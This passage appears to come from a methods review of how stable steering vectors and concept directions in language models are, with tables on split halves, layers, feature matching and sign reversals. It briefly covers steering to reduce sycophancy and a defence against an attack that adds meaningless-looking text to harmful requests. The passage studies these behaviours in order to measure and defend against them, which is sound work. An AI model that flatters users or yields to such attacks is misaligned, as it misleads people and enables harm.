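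Much of the overlap comes from a few patterns common to many concepts. In the researchers' SVD of all 1,036 Qwen vectors, the first component separated positive concepts from negative ones and accounted for 24 per cent of the total squared length. Four components accounted for 50 per cent, six for 64 per cent and 46 for 90 per cent. The number of directions needed to describe the set therefore depends heavily on the cut-off, even though each vector is precise.

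### Errors that both halves share

Random halves of a dataset contain the same mixture of languages, genres and authors. If that mixture adds a fixed error b to the true direction v, both halves approach v + b as the sample grows, and their cosine approaches 1 however large b is. Similarly, the split-half cosine of 0.98 for a fixed prompt in repeng does not rule out an error shared by both halves.

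To look for such errors, Scherbakov and colleagues held out all the stories from one language, genre or generator and compared the vector from those stories with the vector from the rest. The third column of the table gives the noise formula's estimate of the cosine if the groups differed only by sampling noise.

| Held-out group | Stories per pole in the group | Cosine expected from noise alone | Observed median cosine | Median AUROC on the held-out group |
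|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 200 | 0.991 | 0.947–0.959 | 0.997–0.999 |
| One genre | 100 | 0.985 | 0.914–0.920 | 0.999–1.000 |
| One generator | 500 | 0.994 | 0.865–0.873 | 0.993–0.998 |

The vectors from the two generators were about 30 degrees apart, although each classified the other generator's stories almost perfectly. The split-half correction also works with generators in place of stories. With c at 0.87, it estimates that the full-sample direction is about 15 degrees from the average that many such generators would give, whereas splitting the stories at random suggests an error of only 3 degrees. Even 15 degrees may be too low, because the estimate comes from just two generators, and any tendency shared by all language models would affect both.

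Vocabulary is another possible source of error. For ten concepts, the researchers replaced the 30 most distinctive words of each pole with neutral nouns and recomputed the Qwen vectors. Eight of the new vectors had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The cosine for "utilitarian push" fell to 0.78, while replacing 60 other words left that vector unchanged, so the vector depends substantially on a few words. The split-half cosine is also a poor indicator of sensitivity to the prompt's format. Across concepts, the correlation between the two was no stronger than 0.13 in any model.

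Mislabelled data can give a stable direction with the wrong sign. Henry found that about 72 per cent of the original pairs for one concept, exfiltration, had their positive and negative labels swapped. If the correct average difference is δ, these labels give 0.28δ − 0.72δ = −0.44δ. Two large random halves of the data would give nearly the same reversed direction, so only checking the labels could have revealed the problem. Henry corrected the labels and extracted the concept again.

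### Resampling a vector built from many features

A vector and the parts used to build it can also differ in stability. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) builds steering vectors for several layers from sparse autoencoder features. It links two features in successive chosen layers if they are active on the same inputs and point in similar directions. It keeps the 30 links most specific to the target behaviour, then averages the linked features at each layer.

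The table shows how the results for a small Gemma model changed with different examples. Overlap is the number of links found in both versions divided by the number found in either. The effect is the reduction in the toxicity score or in the probability of a sycophantic answer. With the original examples, the effect was 0.167 for toxicity and 0.070 for sycophancy.

| Comparison | Toxicity: cosine | Toxicity: overlap | Toxicity: effect | Sycophancy: cosine | Sycophancy: overlap | Sycophancy: effect |
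|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random redraws with each other | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.175 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.073 |
| Random redraws with the original | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.175 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.073 |
| New contrast examples of the same kind | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.191 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| Contrast examples from Wikipedia | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.170 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast examples from web pages | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.118 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

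The paper's claim that its vectors are highly stable is based on the first row. An overlap of 0.58 means the two sycophancy redraws shared 22 of their 30 links. Their vectors agreed more closely than that because averaging reduces the effect of any one link.

The other rows are less reassuring. The redraws agreed better with each other than with the original, but they came from fixed pools and may have shared examples, which would raise their cosine. Switching to new contrast examples of the same kind also removed most of the effect on sycophancy, although the sycophancy vector had looked the more stable of the two in the first row. For toxicity, even unrelated web text gave a vector that worked. An analyst who changed only the random seed would have missed this difference between the two behaviours.

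### Stability across layers

A concept's direction can be stable at one layer but very different a few layers later. Henry divided each model's layers into regions around the points where a concept's positive and negative examples separated most clearly. Across 493 combinations of model and concept, the directions at the first and last layers of a region had an average absolute cosine of 0.285, or an angle of about 73 degrees. This is far below the split-half cosine of 0.970 in the seven stable models, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain most of the change.

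The gap is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. Henry measured the split-half cosine where separation was strongest, and the direction at the start of a region is likely to be noisier. The direction can also change more across a wider region, so the average depends on where the method sets the region boundaries. But an analyst shouldn't extract a direction at one layer and assume it represents the same concept at another.

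Ablating a direction after it has stopped turning works better than ablating it at the peak, but the advantage seems to come from intervening later in the model. Henry ablated directions just after each region ended, and this reduced the final separation more than ablating at the peak did in 341 of 493 cases. Compared with ablating at other layers of similar depth, it reduced the separation more in only 263 cases, or 53 per cent, which is consistent with chance.

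The choice of layer was less stable than the direction. In the seven models with high split-half cosines, the two halves of the data led to the same layer for only 6 to 14 of the 17 concepts.

### Matching one set of directions to another

Methods such as sparse autoencoders return thousands of directions in no particular order, so the analyst must pair them up before comparing two runs. Taking the nearest neighbour of each direction can overstate the agreement. Suppose run A gives directions at 25 and 65 degrees in a plane, and run B gives directions at 42 and 0 degrees. The cosines are:

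| | B1, 42 degrees | B2, 0 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| A1, 25 degrees | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| A2, 65 degrees | 0.92 | 0.42 |

Both A1 and A2 are closest to B1, so nearest-neighbour matching uses B1 twice and never uses B2. One-to-one matching uses each direction at most once. If the analyst pairs the closest two first, A1 goes with B1, which leaves A2 and B2 with a cosine of only 0.42. Maximising the total cosine instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, and both cosines exceed 0.9. The share of matched directions therefore depends on the pairing rule as well as the cosine threshold.

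*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compares sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of two text-embedding models. Between autoencoders trained on different datasets, 26 to 59 per cent of the features matched. For PCA, the share was usually zero and never more than 15 per cent. About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Peng and colleagues argue that a larger dictionary adds rarer features while keeping the most common ones. An unmatched feature may therefore be noise or a real feature that is rare in the other dataset.

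*DUNE*, a paper on vision models by Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), classifies PCA as stable over repeated runs and ordinary sparse autoencoders as unstable. This doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues' results, because repeating a method on the same data is a different test from changing the data.

### Comparing subspaces with principal angles

If two runs find the same plane but choose different axes within it, matching individual directions can make the runs look unrelated. Principal angles compare the planes themselves. The analyst puts an orthonormal basis for each subspace in the columns of matrices A and B, then computes the singular values of AᵀB, which are the cosines of the principal angles. Rotating the first basis by a rotation matrix R replaces A with AR, and (AR)ᵀB = RᵀAᵀB has the same singular values as AᵀB, so the choice of axes doesn't affect the result.

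The table compares the plane of the first two coordinate axes in three dimensions with two other planes.

| Axes of the second plane | Axes matched at a cosine of 0.9 | Principal angles |
|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0) | 0 of 2 | 0° and 0° |
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.87) | 1 of 2 | 0° and 60° |

The first comparison describes the same plane in two ways, so the principal angles are the right measure for ablating the whole plane, and the matching score is the right measure for steering along one axis. In the second comparison, the planes share one line, and their principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees. Averaging the two angles would partly hide the 60-degree difference.

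Principal angles can also help choose a rank. The analyst computes subspaces of each size from two halves of the data and looks for sizes at which the largest angle between the two subspaces is small. In the earlier example with eigenvalues of 10, 9.9 and 3, this test would support keeping two components.

Large subspaces overlap even when they are unrelated. Two 30-dimensional subspaces of a 50-dimensional space share at least 10 dimensions, so at least 10 of their principal angles are zero. The angles also don't measure differences in rank, since a line inside a plane makes an angle of zero with it. Analysts should report both ranks and compare the angles with those for random subspaces of the same sizes.

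### When absolute cosines hide a reversal

Suppose an analyst runs the llama.cpp tool several times on the same prompts and compares each vector with the first. The cosines might be 0.99, −0.98, −0.99 and 0.98. Their absolute values average 0.985, which suggests excellent stability, but half of the vectors would steer the model the wrong way. The signed values distinguish three cases:

| Signed cosines | Absolute cosines | Interpretation |
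|---|---|---|
| All near 1 | All near 1 | Axis and sign both stable |
| Some near 1, others near −1 | All near 1 | Axis stable, sign arbitrary |
| Widely spread | Widely spread | Axis unstable |

Absolute values are appropriate when the sign has no meaning yet, as with unoriented principal components. Scherbakov and colleagues used absolute correlations for this reason when they matched the SVD components of their concept vectors across models. Absolute values also suit directions that the analyst will only ablate, since ablation doesn't depend on sign. For steering, projection scores and thresholds, the analyst should orient the directions before reporting signed cosines.

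Henry's labels were the same at every layer, so a change in the sign of the difference in means between layers would be a real reversal. However, Henry compared layers using absolute cosines, on the grounds that the sign depends only on how the labels are coded. With absolute cosines, a 180-degree turn gives the same result as no rotation.

### A practical order for the tests

The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most compute. This order also makes failures easier to interpret, because a direction that changes with the solver's random seed will probably fail the later tests too.

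| Step | Test | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat with a fixed seed, then with several others | Randomness in the solver or in the choice of examples |
| 2 | Compare split halves | Too few examples, or no dominant axis |
| 3 | Extract the direction from fresh datasets | Bias common to the original examples |
| 4 | Check the sign on held-out labelled data | Swapped labels, or a reversal on new data |
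| 5 | Steer with both signs | Different signs for detecting and producing the concept |
| 6 | Steer or ablate with random directions | Effects that any disturbance would cause |

Fixing the seed requires fixing every source of randomness. In one of Henry's comparisons, the program chose its contrast pairs with a seed that changed on each run, so nobody can draw the same sample again. The emotion-vector script *train with library* had the same fault. Saving the list of selected examples avoids the problem.

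For the second step, the analyst should keep the members of each contrast pair together and repeat the split several times. The cosine between halves can also be used to estimate how much more data to collect. If halves of 50 pairs give a cosine of 0.8, then k is 12.5, and a cosine of 0.95 would need samples of about 240 pairs each.

Fresh datasets should differ in something that might affect the result, such as the author, topic or prompt format. The third and fourth steps measure different things. A direction can change by 30 degrees and still classify new examples correctly, and a stable direction can score below chance, as some truth probes did on negated statements.

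Scherbakov and colleagues checked the signs of their vectors on real text by searching 128,000 chatbot conversations and 128,000 web passages for examples of each pole. A judge model confirmed the expected pole in about half of the texts that the vectors selected. The judge was given the pole that each marked phrase was supposed to express, which may have biased it toward agreeing. Swapping the two labels in some of the texts would show how often the label changed the judge's answer.

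For the fifth step, the two signs need separate scores. Scherbakov and colleagues steered toward both poles of 1,035 concepts, using prompts that favoured neither, and a judge scored the answers for expression of the concept, relevance and fluency. Averaged over both signs, the combined score at each model's best setting was between 1.18 and 1.27 out of 2, but such an average could conceal a vector that works in only one direction. At the highest strength, subtracting the vector made 47 per cent of Qwen's answers highly repetitive, compared with 17 per cent when adding it.

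Steering along random directions shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. Scherbakov and colleagues tried to counter an attack that adds meaningless-looking text to harmful requests. Steering against the concepts the attack activated lowered Qwen's average harmfulness score from 0.527 to 0.079. Random directions of the same size lowered it to 0.377, so about a third of the improvement did not depend on the chosen concepts. In Llama, the chosen directions lowered the score from 0.340 to 0.201, while random ones lowered it only to 0.332.

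Random directions are a much weaker control for ablation. In Henry's tests, ablating the concept direction reduced separation by 66 per cent on average, compared with 0.07 per cent for a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction has almost no overlap with the concept, so ablating nearly any direction related to the examples would reduce separation more. Random directions can also be too weak a control for steering. At layer 10 of the Qwen model, Scherbakov and colleagues found that the multilayer perceptron counteracted a small push along a random direction almost twice as strongly as one along a concept vector.

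Comparing the vector with one for a related concept is a stricter test. For the warmth vector, the analyst could also steer with the empathy vector at the same strength and ask a judge to rate the warmth of both sets of answers. If the ratings are the same, the effect is real but not specific to warmth.
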